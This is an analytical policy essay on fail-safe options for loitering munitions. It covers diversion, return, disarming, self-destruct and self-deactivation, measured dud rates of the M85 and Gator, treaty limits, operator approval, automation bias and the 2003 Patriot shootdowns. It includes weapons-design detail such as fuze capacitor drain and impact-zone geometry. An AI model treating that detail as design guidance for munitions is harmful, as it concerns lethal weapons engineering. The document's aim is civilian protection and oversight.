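The munition has 70 minutes of fuel. It needs 24 minutes to reach the recovery site, 60 kilometres away, at 2.5 kilometres a minute, and it keeps a five-minute reserve, so it can hold for 41 minutes before it must leave.

To divert, the munition flies to a place that planners have checked beforehand, such as an empty field, and dives into it. Planners need enough of these places that the munition can glide to one if its engine fails. From 500 metres up, at the eight-to-one glide assumed earlier, it can glide four kilometres. A single impact point in the middle would be within reach from only half of the square. Four points, one at the centre of each quarter, would put every part of the square within about 3.5 kilometres of one. A headwind of ten metres a second would shorten the glide to about three kilometres, so planners who expected wind would need more points or more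 height.

Each point also needs empty ground around it. If fragments are dangerous up to 120 metres away and the position error is 30 metres, the empty circle needs a radius of 150 metres and covers about 0.07 square kilometres. After half an hour without satellite navigation, at the optimistic drift rate used earlier, the required radius grows to 1,076 metres and the area to 3.6 square kilometres. Few inhabited regions have four empty circles of that size in every 100 square kilometres.

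Returning saves the munition if it can land without damage. To return, it needs a working engine, accurate navigation, a safe fuze and some way for friendly air defences to recognise it. Besides the dangers to its own side described earlier, an enemy drone could follow it back and find the launch truck.

The runtime monitor turns the aircraft back at the edge of the square, which prevents it from returning home or diverting to a point outside. Planners therefore need to approve both the square, where the munition may attack, and a larger area with a route home, where it may fly but not attack. The monitor should switch to the larger area only after confirming that the attack function is locked.

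### What happens to the explosive

Most military fuzes keep a barrier between a small, sensitive detonator and the main charge, and arming removes it. Disarming puts the barrier back, so it needs power and a mechanism that can move both ways. A designer can largely avoid the need to disarm by having the fuze arm only in the final dive. A munition that had found no radar by minute 30 would then still be unarmed, and only an aborted dive would require disarming.

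A disarmed warhead still contains explosive. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, describes a test in which unarmed dud bomblets from Norwegian firing trials were put in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling and transport. About 24 percent of these supposedly harmless duds exploded. A small bomblet with a mechanical fuze is a harsh comparison for a loitering munition, but a crew approaching one after a heavy landing would want evidence that its fuze is safer.

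A self-neutralising device might burn out the firing circuit. The device has to work, and nobody can use the munition again without repairing it.

Self-deactivation needs the least to work, because it happens when a component runs out. In many electronic fuzes, a capacitor stores the energy that fires the detonator, and a resistor can drain it. After *t* seconds without power, the voltage has fallen to e^(−*t*/*τ*) of its starting value, where *τ* depends on the components. If the detonator needs at least a third of the starting voltage and *τ* is 100 seconds, the fuze cannot fire after about 110 seconds. But a working battery could recharge the capacitor. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's rules on landmines, counts a munition as self-deactivating only if the exhaustion is "irreversible", so the battery has to run down as well.

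Self-destruction removes the explosive and most of what an enemy could learn from the aircraft. It also endangers anyone nearby, and it often relies on the same detonator as an ordinary attack, so a failed detonator can prevent both.

| Fallback | Trigger | What must still work | Who is at risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break off and keep searching | Target lost, or attack would cross a limit, with time left | Engine, navigation, seeker, limit checks | People near any later target | Perhaps one target |
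| Hold | Waiting for a position fix or an operator's answer | Engine, navigation, timer | People under the circle | Fuel, and so reach |
| Divert to a safe impact point | No attack can finish, or an abort during the dive | Steering and position estimate | Anyone who has moved to the point | The munition; some wreckage for the enemy |
| Return and land | No attack can finish, and a safe route exists | Engine, navigation, recognition by friendly forces, safe fuze | Friendly troops, people under the route, recovery crew | Recovery effort; may reveal the launch site |
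| Disarm | Attack called off or permission expired | Fuze power and a reversible barrier | Whoever finds or collects it | Explosive and electronics stay intact |
| Self-destruct | Timer, low fuel or loss of control | Detonator and its power supply | People nearby at that moment | The munition, but few secrets |
| Self-neutralise | Timer, command or landing | The neutralising device | Finders and clearance crews | No reuse without repair; explosive remains |
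| Self-deactivate | A component runs out | Only the drain | People nearby until it runs out, then clearance crews | Explosive and electronics remain |

### Farmland, town and sea

Suppose the half-hour has passed, the link is down and the munition is 500 metres up. The best choice depends heavily on how many people are below. A circle with a 120-metre radius covers about 0.045 square kilometres. On average, it would contain about two people in farmland with 40 people per square kilometre, and about 226 in a town with 5,000 per square kilometre.

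| | Farmland | Town | Open sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Fly to a checked empty field and explode there | Leave with the fuze safe, then explode at a checked point outside the town | Fly clear of ships, dive into the water and explode |
| Engine has failed | Glide to the nearest checked field and explode there | Glide to the largest checked open space with the warhead neutralised | Glide away from known ships and explode on impact |
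| Engine has failed and position is unreliable | Self-destruct at height | Neutralise if the device is reliable enough, otherwise self-destruct at height | Self-destruct at height |
| Self-destruct or neutralisation has failed | Self-deactivate, and search for the wreck | Self-deactivate, and evacuate the area around the wreck | Self-deactivate and sink, and warn shipping |

The hardest case is over a town, when the engine has failed and the munition can no longer determine its position. If walls shelter nine people in ten, an explosion on the ground would injure about 23 people. Suppose that an explosion at 500 metres would injure 0.2 people on average, through falling debris. Neutralising the warhead and letting the munition come down is then better only if the chance of the warhead exploding anyway is below 0.2/23, or a little under 1 percent. Counting injuries from the crash itself would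 lower that threshold. The 0.2 is a guess, but the calculation shows that the designer needs to measure how often a neutralised warhead still explodes.

Over farmland, the same explosion at height would injure 0.0016 people on average, because the population density is 125 times lower. Neutralised munitions left in unknown fields would injure more people on average than that if even one in a hundred injured somebody. People can cordon off a street within minutes of a crash, but a farmer may not find a wreck until months later.

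At sea, a munition whose seeker covers a wide enough range of frequencies could use the signals from merchant ships' navigation radars to keep clear of the ships. It would not detect small boats without radar. Planners should also avoid shallow water, where a trawler may bring up an unexploded warhead in its nets.

Returning does not appear in the table because the example munition has no landing gear and nobody has shown that its fuze would survive a crash landing. A design that could confirm its fuze was safe and land gently might reasonably make returning its first choice whenever all its systems are working.

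### An hour for a drifting mine

Governments agreed on fail-safe rules for weapons long before loitering munitions existed. Mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking Chinese boats after the fighting ended. In 1907, a peace conference at The Hague adopted a convention on naval mines that forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

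These rules cover three of the limits in a modern operating envelope. The drifting mine has a time limit, the anchored mine may act only in one place, and the torpedo gets one attempt. The drifting mine's hour starts when control ends, like a lost-link timer. If the radar munition lost its link on entering the square, a 1907-style hour would expire 30 minutes after the commander's permission to search had ended, with 40 minutes of fuel left.

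The convention sets no failure rate and requires no tests. States that did not yet have suitable mines promised only to convert their stock "as soon as possible". The rules apply only when every country in a war has joined the convention. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, the convention has therefore never strictly applied in any war since, but it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

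The landmine protocol of 1996 is much more exact. It allows at most 10 percent of scattered anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. The second limit relies on a back-up that makes the mines self-deactivate. If 10 percent of mines fail to self-destruct and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1 percent of cases, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But if a hard landing disabled both mechanisms in one mine out of 200 and left the mine able to explode, the design would miss the 120-day limit however good each mechanism was on its own.

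Under the protocol's limits, up to 100 out of 1,000 activated mines could still be lying there after 30 days. Of those, 99 could meet the 120-day limit while still containing explosive, as long as they no longer worked as mines. Mines that never activated do not count, though the concrete-mixer test suggests that they may still be dangerous. The protocol requires such mechanisms in anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible", and it does not apply to anti-ship mines.

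Cluster munitions release many small bombs, called submunitions, over an area. The ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) reproduces the treaty that bans most of them. To be exempt, a weapon must meet the conditions mentioned earlier, on the number of submunitions and how they engage targets. Each submunition must also weigh more than four kilograms and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The text does not use the term "sensor-fuzed weapon", but these conditions fit artillery shells such as Germany's SMArt 155, which releases two submunitions that each search for an armoured vehicle.

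The treaty sets no limit on how often the two mechanisms may fail. It is far easier for an inspector to check that a submunition contains them than to establish how they perform in a war. But a state could satisfy this part of the exemption with mechanisms that often fail. The other conditions limit the damage, because a weapon with two submunitions cannot leave more than two duds.

### How often self-destruct fails

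During the negotiations on that treaty, some governments wanted to exempt cluster munitions with self-destructing submunitions. Their main example was the Israeli M85, a bomblet with a mechanical fuze and a back-up self-destruct device. Manufacturers and some governments put its failure rate below 1 percent. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006 and estimated that about 10 percent had failed. Inter Press Service reported that independent studies in real conditions had found failure rates of 5 to 10 percent.

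King and colleagues worked with Norwegian People's Aid, which wanted a broad ban, and the Norwegian government funded their work. But they cautiously excluded containers that had not opened properly, and their results were similar at three sites. They also acknowledge that the M85 failed much less often than American bomblets without self-destruct, although they could not tell how much of the difference came from the self-destruct device.

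The gap between the tests and Lebanon arises because testers usually fire the bomblets onto hard ground, where the impact fuze works well and the self-destruct device is rarely needed. A poor self-destruct device can therefore pass a test. Suppose, using invented rates, that the device fails 30 percent of the time when it is needed. If the impact fuze fails 2 percent of the time on a hard test range, only 0.6 percent of bomblets become duds. If the fuze fails 30 percent of the time on soft ground, 9 percent become duds with the same device.

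A single cause could also disable both the impact fuze and the self-destruct. Many of the duds that King and colleagues examined had been damaged as they left the shell, or had collided with other bomblets, before the fuze could arm, and neither mechanism could then work.

Some manufacturers and governments responded with a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only duds that had armed. The M85's rate by this measure was 0.06 percent. King and colleagues reject the distinction because rough handling can arm an unarmed dud and then set it off.

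The United States had a similar dispute over the mines it used in the 1991 Gulf War. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, nearly all of them Gators, which aircraft scatter from canisters. Crews set them to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. In *Military Operations* (2002), the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, compared the military's claims with a clearance company's findings in Kuwait. The Pentagon's mine office claimed only one mine in 10,000 failed to self-destruct, which implies about 12 failures in the whole war. The company, Conventional Munitions Systems, reported 1,977 unexploded American mines in one of seven clearance sectors.

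The Department of Defense replied that the company had misidentified some of what it found. It pointed out that the company had counted 746 duds of one artillery-delivered mine, the RAAM, although American forces had fired only 432. The count for another artillery mine, the ADAM, also looks suspicious, since 185 duds out of 432 fired would be a 43 percent failure rate.

The official figure is not credible even if the objection is correct. Without either artillery mine, the count still includes 1,046 Gators, or 0.9 percent of all those dropped, and they come from a single sector. The number would fall to 12 only if the company had been wrong about almost 99 percent of them. A Pentagon programme manager who visited the clearance work thought its methods and records were thorough and accurate, and the department gave the GAO no alternative count. According to the Army's own 1998 field manual,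 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended.

| Munition | Official or makers' figure | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| M85 bomblet, Lebanon | Under 1% | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at three sites (King and colleagues) |
| Gator mine, Kuwait | 0.01% | At least 0.9%, from a disputed count (GAO) |
| RAAM mine, Army study of 2000 | 0.01% | Over 7% with short-duration fuzes, over 10% with long-duration fuzes (GAO) |
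| M42/M46 bomblet, no self-destruct | 2–4% | Over 14% in the same Army study (GAO) |

The table mixes different kinds of failure, because the Army's dud rates for RAAM may include mines that never armed. Even so, a failure rate of a few percent would be within the 10 percent that the landmine protocol allows at 30 days. The United States officially claimed far greater reliability than the treaty requires, and the field evidence contradicts that claim more clearly than it shows a breach of the later treaty limit.

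The mine office also reported that none of the nearly 67,000 mines tested over 14 years had remained live. If the tests were independent, the true failure rate was probably below about one in 22,000, but only in conditions like those at the proving ground. According to Army manuals, the mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces. In one Gator test, an anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but went off when somebody picked it up and shook it.

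*Notice of Re-Release* (Norwegian People's Aid, 2025), published with a new issue of the M85 study after Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty, argues that no new design on the market changes the study's main conclusions. Its strongest argument is that, at a 10 percent failure rate, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles carrying 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500.

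A loitering munition carries one warhead, and its fuze does not have to survive the violent spin and ejection that damaged so many M85s. Its failure rate could well be lower than the M85's, but nobody should assume this without tests in which the self-destruct has to work after a rough landing, a loss of power or damage from enemy fire. Each failure is also more dangerous, since one warhead may contain many times as much explosive as a bomblet.

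### What current loitering munitions are said to do

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types of loitering munition and found that manufacturers present most of them as having a human who authorises each strike and can "abort" or "wave off" an attack if the situation changes. After a wave-off, the munition usually pulls out of its attack and can try again. Bode and Watts relied on public material, much of it from manufacturers, and stress that it reveals little about human control in practice.

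The Harpy is an exception because it does not rely on an operator to approve strikes. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) calls it a "fire and forget" weapon, so the munition alone must carry out any fallback. The account of its fallbacks given earlier comes from an enthusiast site, which is weak evidence. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any armed force has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

IAI's Harop, a later relative, carries a camera so that a remote operator can choose the target. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), it can search for nine hours, resists satellite jamming and lets its operator abort an attack. The brochure does not mention self-destruction, landing or what happens after nine hours. That omission matters more for the Harop than for a short-range munition. After 20 minutes of transit and 30 of search, a Harop would have more than eight hours of flight left, so a self-destruct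 triggered only when the fuel ran out would come far too late.

The Mini Harpy combines the two approaches. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) promises "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets. The company also promises that operators can stop an attack at any stage, but this cannot be literally true of any diving weapon. The point of no return, as calculated earlier, is 4.5 seconds before impact. If an operator needs two seconds to react and the command takes half a second to arrive, the operator must see the problem at least seven seconds before impact.

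Rafael and Teledyne FLIR advertise that their small hovering munitions, the FireFly and the Rogue 1, can fly back for another mission if the operator calls off the attack. Teledyne says that a mechanical barrier in the Rogue 1's fuze makes this safe. These are also sales claims, but they suggest that recovery is practical for a light aircraft that can land vertically near its operator. Bringing a radar-hunting munition back across a front line is much harder.

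A buyer's contract should therefore require an abort function and also specify where the munition goes after an abort, whether its fuze returns to a safe state, what it does if no second attack follows, and how often each step has worked in trials.

### Does a returning munition endanger its own side?

A returning munition can endanger its own side, so commanders have good reason to dislike the idea. The danger is greatest when the fuze may still be armed, the aircraft is damaged, or the enemy can provoke returns by jamming. Crews of piloted aircraft face a similar problem. In July 2013 two American Harriers dropped four unarmed bombs, two of them inert, into Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. Boats were near their practice target, and the jets did not have enough fuel to land with the bombs on board.

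An unexploded weapon left in the field can also endanger friendly troops, because an army may advance into the area it has just attacked. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) found that American submunitions killed at least 25 American personnel in the Gulf War, although the Army blamed 16 of those deaths on improper handling. American duds also delayed operations. One division chose a supply route littered with them, and bomb-disposal teams took about five days to clear a path two lanes wide.

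Poor records made this worse. An Army report found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, so ground units later ended up in minefields they did not know about. The landmine protocol requires forces to record the estimated location of scattered mines and their self-destruct times. A loitering munition could transmit its position just before it comes down. If the link fails, the force should record the planned impact points and treat the whole area the munition could have reached as suspect.

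An armed return is therefore a bad default, but some returns are less dangerous than others. A munition that has confirmed that its fuze is safe, follows a reserved route and lands well away from people may be less dangerous to its own side than a dud left on a future supply route. If it cannot confirm that the fuze is safe, it should not return.

### Can the enemy capture it?

An enemy who recovers an intact munition gets its explosive, its electronics and possibly its stored target profiles. The profiles could be the most damaging loss, because radar crews could change their signals to avoid a match. Iran showed why armed forces worry about this when it captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed aircraft that closely resembled it.

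Self-destruction cannot protect a weapon's secrets for long if an army uses the weapon in large numbers, because an enemy laboratory may need only one surviving munition. If self-destruction fails 1 percent of the time and 100 munitions have to rely on it, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. At the M85's failure rate of 10 percent, about ten of the 100 would survive.

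Designers can protect the weapon's data without exploding the warhead. They can store the target profiles in memory that loses its contents when the power fails, encrypt the rest and erase the keys as soon as the fallback begins. A small charge could destroy the seeker's processor with much less danger to people nearby than the warhead would pose. None of this protects the airframe or the engine, but those are usually less secret. Rivals can also get hold of a design without capturing a weapon. According to DIMSE, a database on Israel's arms trade and security exports, Israel sold Harpys to China in 1995, and China later unveiled a munition of the same type.

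A more dangerous response would be to make the munition explode when somebody tries to open it. The landmine protocol prohibits such anti-handling devices if they can keep working after a self-deactivating mine has stopped functioning. The same rule would make sense for loitering munitions, since the first person to touch one may be a child or a clearance worker.

### What does an abort cost?

An abort can let a lawful target escape, and a surviving air-defence radar may help to shoot down a friendly aircraft an hour later. Supporters of strict fallbacks should take that risk seriously, and it can be estimated. In the earlier search for missile launchers among lorries, the commander began with a 50 percent chance that the launchers had left. The first half-hour carried a 26 percent chance of a correct attack and an 8 percent chance of a wrong one. If nothing happened, a second half-hour would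 carry a 16 percent chance of a correct attack and a 9 percent chance of a wrong one.

Stopping at minute 30 would therefore give up a one-in-six chance of destroying a launcher, which could matter a great deal to the crew of an approaching aircraft. Whether that chance justifies searching for another half-hour depends on what the launcher threatens and who is in the lorries, which the commander can judge better than the munition can. If the target is important enough, the commander can approve a longer search at the outset or send a second munition after someone has looked at the area again. Planners can also hold the aircraft back until they know whether the threat is still there.

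Abandoning the attack at the time limit seems least reasonable when the munition has already found the right radar and would hit it three seconds late. Stopping selection early, as described in the previous section, should make such cases rare but cannot eliminate them. A commander who would accept an overrun of a few seconds can write that tolerance into the limit before launch. The designer should not add it without telling the commander, because the limit may mark when friendly troops enter the square.

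## Returning the decision to an operator

The munition can request more time from an operator instead of starting its fallback at minute 30. The American directive allows this option, which is attractive because people may have learned something since launch that the munition cannot detect, such as that refugees have entered the square or that friendly aircraft no longer need the route. The request only helps if the operator has enough information and time to judge the situation and can get a reply to the munition.

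### What a request should contain

The munition should send its request early, while it is still circling. At minute 25, for example, it could report that its time limit is about to expire and that an answer must arrive by 29:20, the last moment it may select a target. The message should also give its position and the likely error, its remaining fuel, what it has detected, and the fallback it will begin if nobody replies.

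All of that could fit into about 200 bytes, which a slow radio link of 9,600 bits a second can send in a fifth of a second. A 50-kilobyte photograph would take 42 seconds on the same link, longer than the dive. A munition with a camera should therefore send its pictures well before it needs an answer.

The radar munition has no camera, so its operator would see only a frequency, a pulse pattern and a match score, all of which the software has already used. To make a fresh judgement about the square, the operator needs another source, such as the video that showed refugees beside a radar in the earlier example. Without one, the operator can check that the munition is working properly but has no additional information about who is near the target.

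| Answer | What the operator must specify | What the operator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | A new end time, and a new boundary if the area changes | Whether the last survey of the area still holds, and whether the commander allowed extensions |
| Retarget | A particular object, or a new type of target | What the object is and who is near it |
| Abort | Which fallback to use, if there is a choice | What lies below the munition and where it would come down |

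If an operator picked out one particular radar, the munition would arguably be semi-autonomous for that attack. Adding a new type of target is a much bigger change, because nobody has assessed what else in the square might match it. The commander should decide whether to add one.

Each answer also needs a request number and an expiry time. Suppose the operator approves an attack on one radar, but interference delays the message for two minutes. By then the munition has requested approval to attack a different radar, and an unnumbered "yes" would approve the wrong attack. The munition must also check that the answer is genuine, since an enemy could otherwise authorise attacks by forging approvals.

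The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required an interface that trained operators could readily understand. The 2023 version adds, as an example, that the interface should make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the weapon will perform by itself. Ambiguity of this kind contributed to the destruction of an American jet in 2003.

### Silence means stop

As noted earlier, a weapon that asks for more input under the 2023 wording and gets no reply must terminate the engagement.

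An autonomous weapon needs operator input before any attack beyond its limits. A message such as "attacking in 30 seconds unless you object" does not meet this requirement, because a missing objection is not input. An automatic receipt from the ground station does not count either, since it shows only that a radio received the request. Within its limits, the weapon may attack without operator input, so a designer can still give the operator a veto over those attacks.

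A commander can hardly satisfy the directive by ordering before launch that silence means "carry on", because the directive calls for "additional" input and that order was given before the problem arose. A commander who would accept 40 minutes of searching without contact should set the limit at 40 minutes and base the assessment of the square on that period.

The rule also affects when the munition requests a decision from the operator. The munition must be able to abort the attack while it waits, so if it sends a request during a dive, the reply must arrive while it can still abort.

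### Six requests in 35 seconds

Suppose the munition requests a decision from the operator during its dive, two kilometres from the target and flying at 50 metres a second. Impact is 40 seconds away. If the point of no return is rounded up to five seconds before impact, 35 seconds remain. If the request and reply spend a total of four seconds in transit, the operator has 31 seconds, which is more than enough for a judgement that takes 20.

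If six munitions send one operator a request for a decision at the same moment, the first answer arrives after 24 seconds. The second would arrive after 44 seconds, by which time the munition would already have struck had it kept diving. The operator therefore decides for only one munition, and the other five follow the default.

In general, if each munition is a distance *D* from its target at speed *v*, the point of no return is *p* seconds before impact, the link takes *L* seconds and each judgement takes *j* seconds, the number of requests that one operator can answer in time is

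*n* = (*D*/*v* − *p* − *L*)/*j*, rounded down

To answer all six requests at 20 seconds each, the operator would need to receive them when the munitions were 6.45 kilometres out. Otherwise the operator could spend about five seconds on each, enough to press a button but probably not to look at a radar's surroundings. Asking before the dive works much better, because if the requests arrive at minute 25 and the answers are due by 29:20, the same operator can handle 12.

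An operator whose average workload is low can still receive several dive requests at once. If the six munitions sent their requests at random, each about once every ten minutes, one operator would be busy for only a fifth of the time and would miss about 9 percent of the requests. But munitions launched together reach their time limits together unless planners stagger the limits. A jammer that disrupts one munition's navigation will probably disrupt its neighbours' too, at a time planners cannot control.

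The 20-second figure is also an average. If judgement times followed a skewed (log-normal) distribution with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 10, about 12 percent would take longer than 31 seconds, and the operator would miss those requests even if requests came one at a time.

### How quickly drivers take over

Much of the measured evidence on handing control back to a person comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. A typical participant sat in a simulator while the car drove itself, then had to brake, steer or press a button when an alarm sounded or a hazard appeared. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover took 2.72 seconds. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second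 countdown.

Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers taking over for the second time in an experiment were a second faster than on their first attempt, so an operator who has practised will probably do better than one who has not. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. Part of the measured delay is therefore a choice, and the average is a poor measure of how fast people could respond if they had to.

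A quick response can also be a poor one. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, distinguish the moment when a driver's hands are back on the wheel from the first deliberate steering or braking. Drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet ready in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies and links faster takeovers with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This is only a correlation, and emergencies could cause both the haste and the crashes. But *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which drivers' understanding of the situation affected how well they took over.

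For weapons, 2.72 seconds is best read as an estimate of how long a person needs to begin acting. It does not include the time needed to check, for example, whether a radar stands beside a block of flats. The evidence on takeover times is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that urgent situations shortened takeovers, but in the review of 51 studies, urgent requests were associated with longer ones. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers.

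Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but worsen when the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may treat it as a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. The equivalent for a munition would be to notify the operator early that a decision is coming, then ask for the decision once the operator has the latest picture of the area.

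### A car that gets no answer

United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets rules for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over and intensifies the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking at no more than four metres per second squared.

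At 60 kilometres an hour, the regulation's original speed limit, stopping at that rate takes about four seconds and 35 metres. At 130 kilometres an hour, which later amendments allow, it takes nine seconds and 163 metres. The car therefore has to keep driving safely for nearly 20 seconds after it first signals the driver to take over. A munition likewise needs enough fuel and distance from the target to carry out its fallback after a request to its operator fails.

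The regulation also requires the car to check that its driver is available, for example by detecting that the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and showing signs of activity. Weapon designers could easily copy this. If nobody is at the control station, the station can signal this to the munition, which can then begin its fallback without waiting for a response.

The regulation treats a missing response the same way the American directive does, but the consequences differ. A car stopped on a motorway is in some danger but close to a safe state. A munition has only bad fallback options, so a missed request is more serious. That is a reason for sending requests earlier and staffing the control station better, but not for treating silence as consent.

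### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, destroyed two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq, both times with people at the controls.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for a missile that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Patriot computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft also failed to answer an electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power fault that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

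The British inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so more time would probably have prevented the shootdown. But the Ministry of Defence also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The crew could therefore have refused to fire, but they had little information that might have led them to do so.

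US Central Command's inquiry, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is compatible with the British findings, since the procedures themselves contributed to the shootdown.

Commanders reacted by adding a pause. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that somebody could double-check before a launch. Then radar interference created a false track that resembled a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the launchers were in automatic mode, one fired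 as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not called off the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His account seems fairer because the standby arrangement was supposed to return the decision to a person but gave that person a command whose effect depended on a setting in another unit. A request to extend a search could fail in the same way if "keep ready" also restored permission to attack.

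The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles engaged by Patriot during the 30 days of fighting. Two friendly jets were hit, an error rate of about one in 20,000 flights. But American units made only 11 engagements in total, so Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that 18 percent of engagements hit friendly aircraft. When real threats are rare, a large share of the alarms that reach an operator can be false even if the software seldom makes a mistake. An operator who knows only that the software is highly accurate will trust those alarms far too much.

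The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley questions how much people can achieve in that role, because they are bad at staying alert through long quiet periods and slow to understand a situation they haven't been following. He reports that similar mistakes recurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. His evidence supports the board's aim but suggests that an approval step will do little unless crews also get better information and longer training.

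The parallel with a loitering munition is imperfect. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting could have killed them. An operator considering another half-hour of search usually faces no such threat, so they can refuse when in doubt.

### A new decision or a reflex

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Hawley attributes automation bias among Patriot crews to drills that rewarded correct routines over judgement, and to the Army's failure to tell crews about classification errors already found in tests. He argues that soldiers who simply go along with the machine's recommendations are not supervising it effectively.

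A little knowledge of AI may make automation bias worse. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's rewrite of the directive, and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on this in 2024. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with slightly more tended to rely on it too heavily. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so trained crews may behave differently. Still, an armed force should be wary of giving its operators only a short introductory course.

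An operator asked to approve an extension makes a new decision when they could reasonably have answered differently. That requires information about the target area that was not available at launch, time to consider it and real freedom to refuse. Designers can help by showing the evidence against the extension first. In the earlier search for missile launchers, the chance that the launchers had left rose from 50 to 69 percent after half an hour without an attack. An operator who sees that figure is more likely to ask for a new survey than one who sees a green light beside the word "extend".

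Making the operator type a new end time would prevent an accidental approval. It would not guarantee that the operator thinks about the decision, because people can learn to type "30" as automatically as they press a button. Changing what operators know before they decide is more promising than adding steps to the approval.

Supervising several weapons leaves less attention for each. In a simulation that Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight. Their performance and awareness of the situation were markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The researchers suggested that performance declines once people are busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

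One person may be unable to take charge of 12 weapons safely, because the weapons' requests may all arrive at once. Forces should base the number of weapons per operator on the largest burst of requests they expect.

### When the link fails

A munition usually detects a lost link when regular signals from the ground stop arriving. The designer has to decide how many missed signals are enough. Suppose the station sends one every second and ordinary fading blocks a fifth of them at random. If the munition declares the link lost after five misses in a row, it has about a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm in half an hour. Waiting for ten misses cuts the chance to about one in 7,000, but the munition travels 500 metres in those ten seconds. Real fading often comes in longer bursts, for instance when a hill blocks the signal, so designers would need measurements from similar terrain.

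The link between the operator and the munition can fail in one direction while the other still works. A jammer interferes with receivers, and one beside the target is usually much closer to the munition's receiver than to the operator's. The operator may therefore keep seeing the munition's requests while none of the answers get through. The munition should confirm every command it receives, and the operator's screen should show an abort as complete only after that confirmation. When the link returns, the munition should discard expired commands and report its condition. If its permission to search has expired in the meantime, regaining contact should not restore that permission.

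In the 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed. They could still finish an attack on a target that an authorised operator had already selected. A weapon had to meet this requirement to use the normal approval route, but one that did not could still, in principle, go to senior officials for review.

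The 2023 directive omits that sentence. The definitions preserve much of its effect, because a weapon intended to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and a semi-autonomous weapon with such a mode loses its automatic exemption from senior review. But designers now have to work out for themselves which behaviour to prevent. Restoring the sentence would specify that behaviour exactly, as the older text did, with little drawback.

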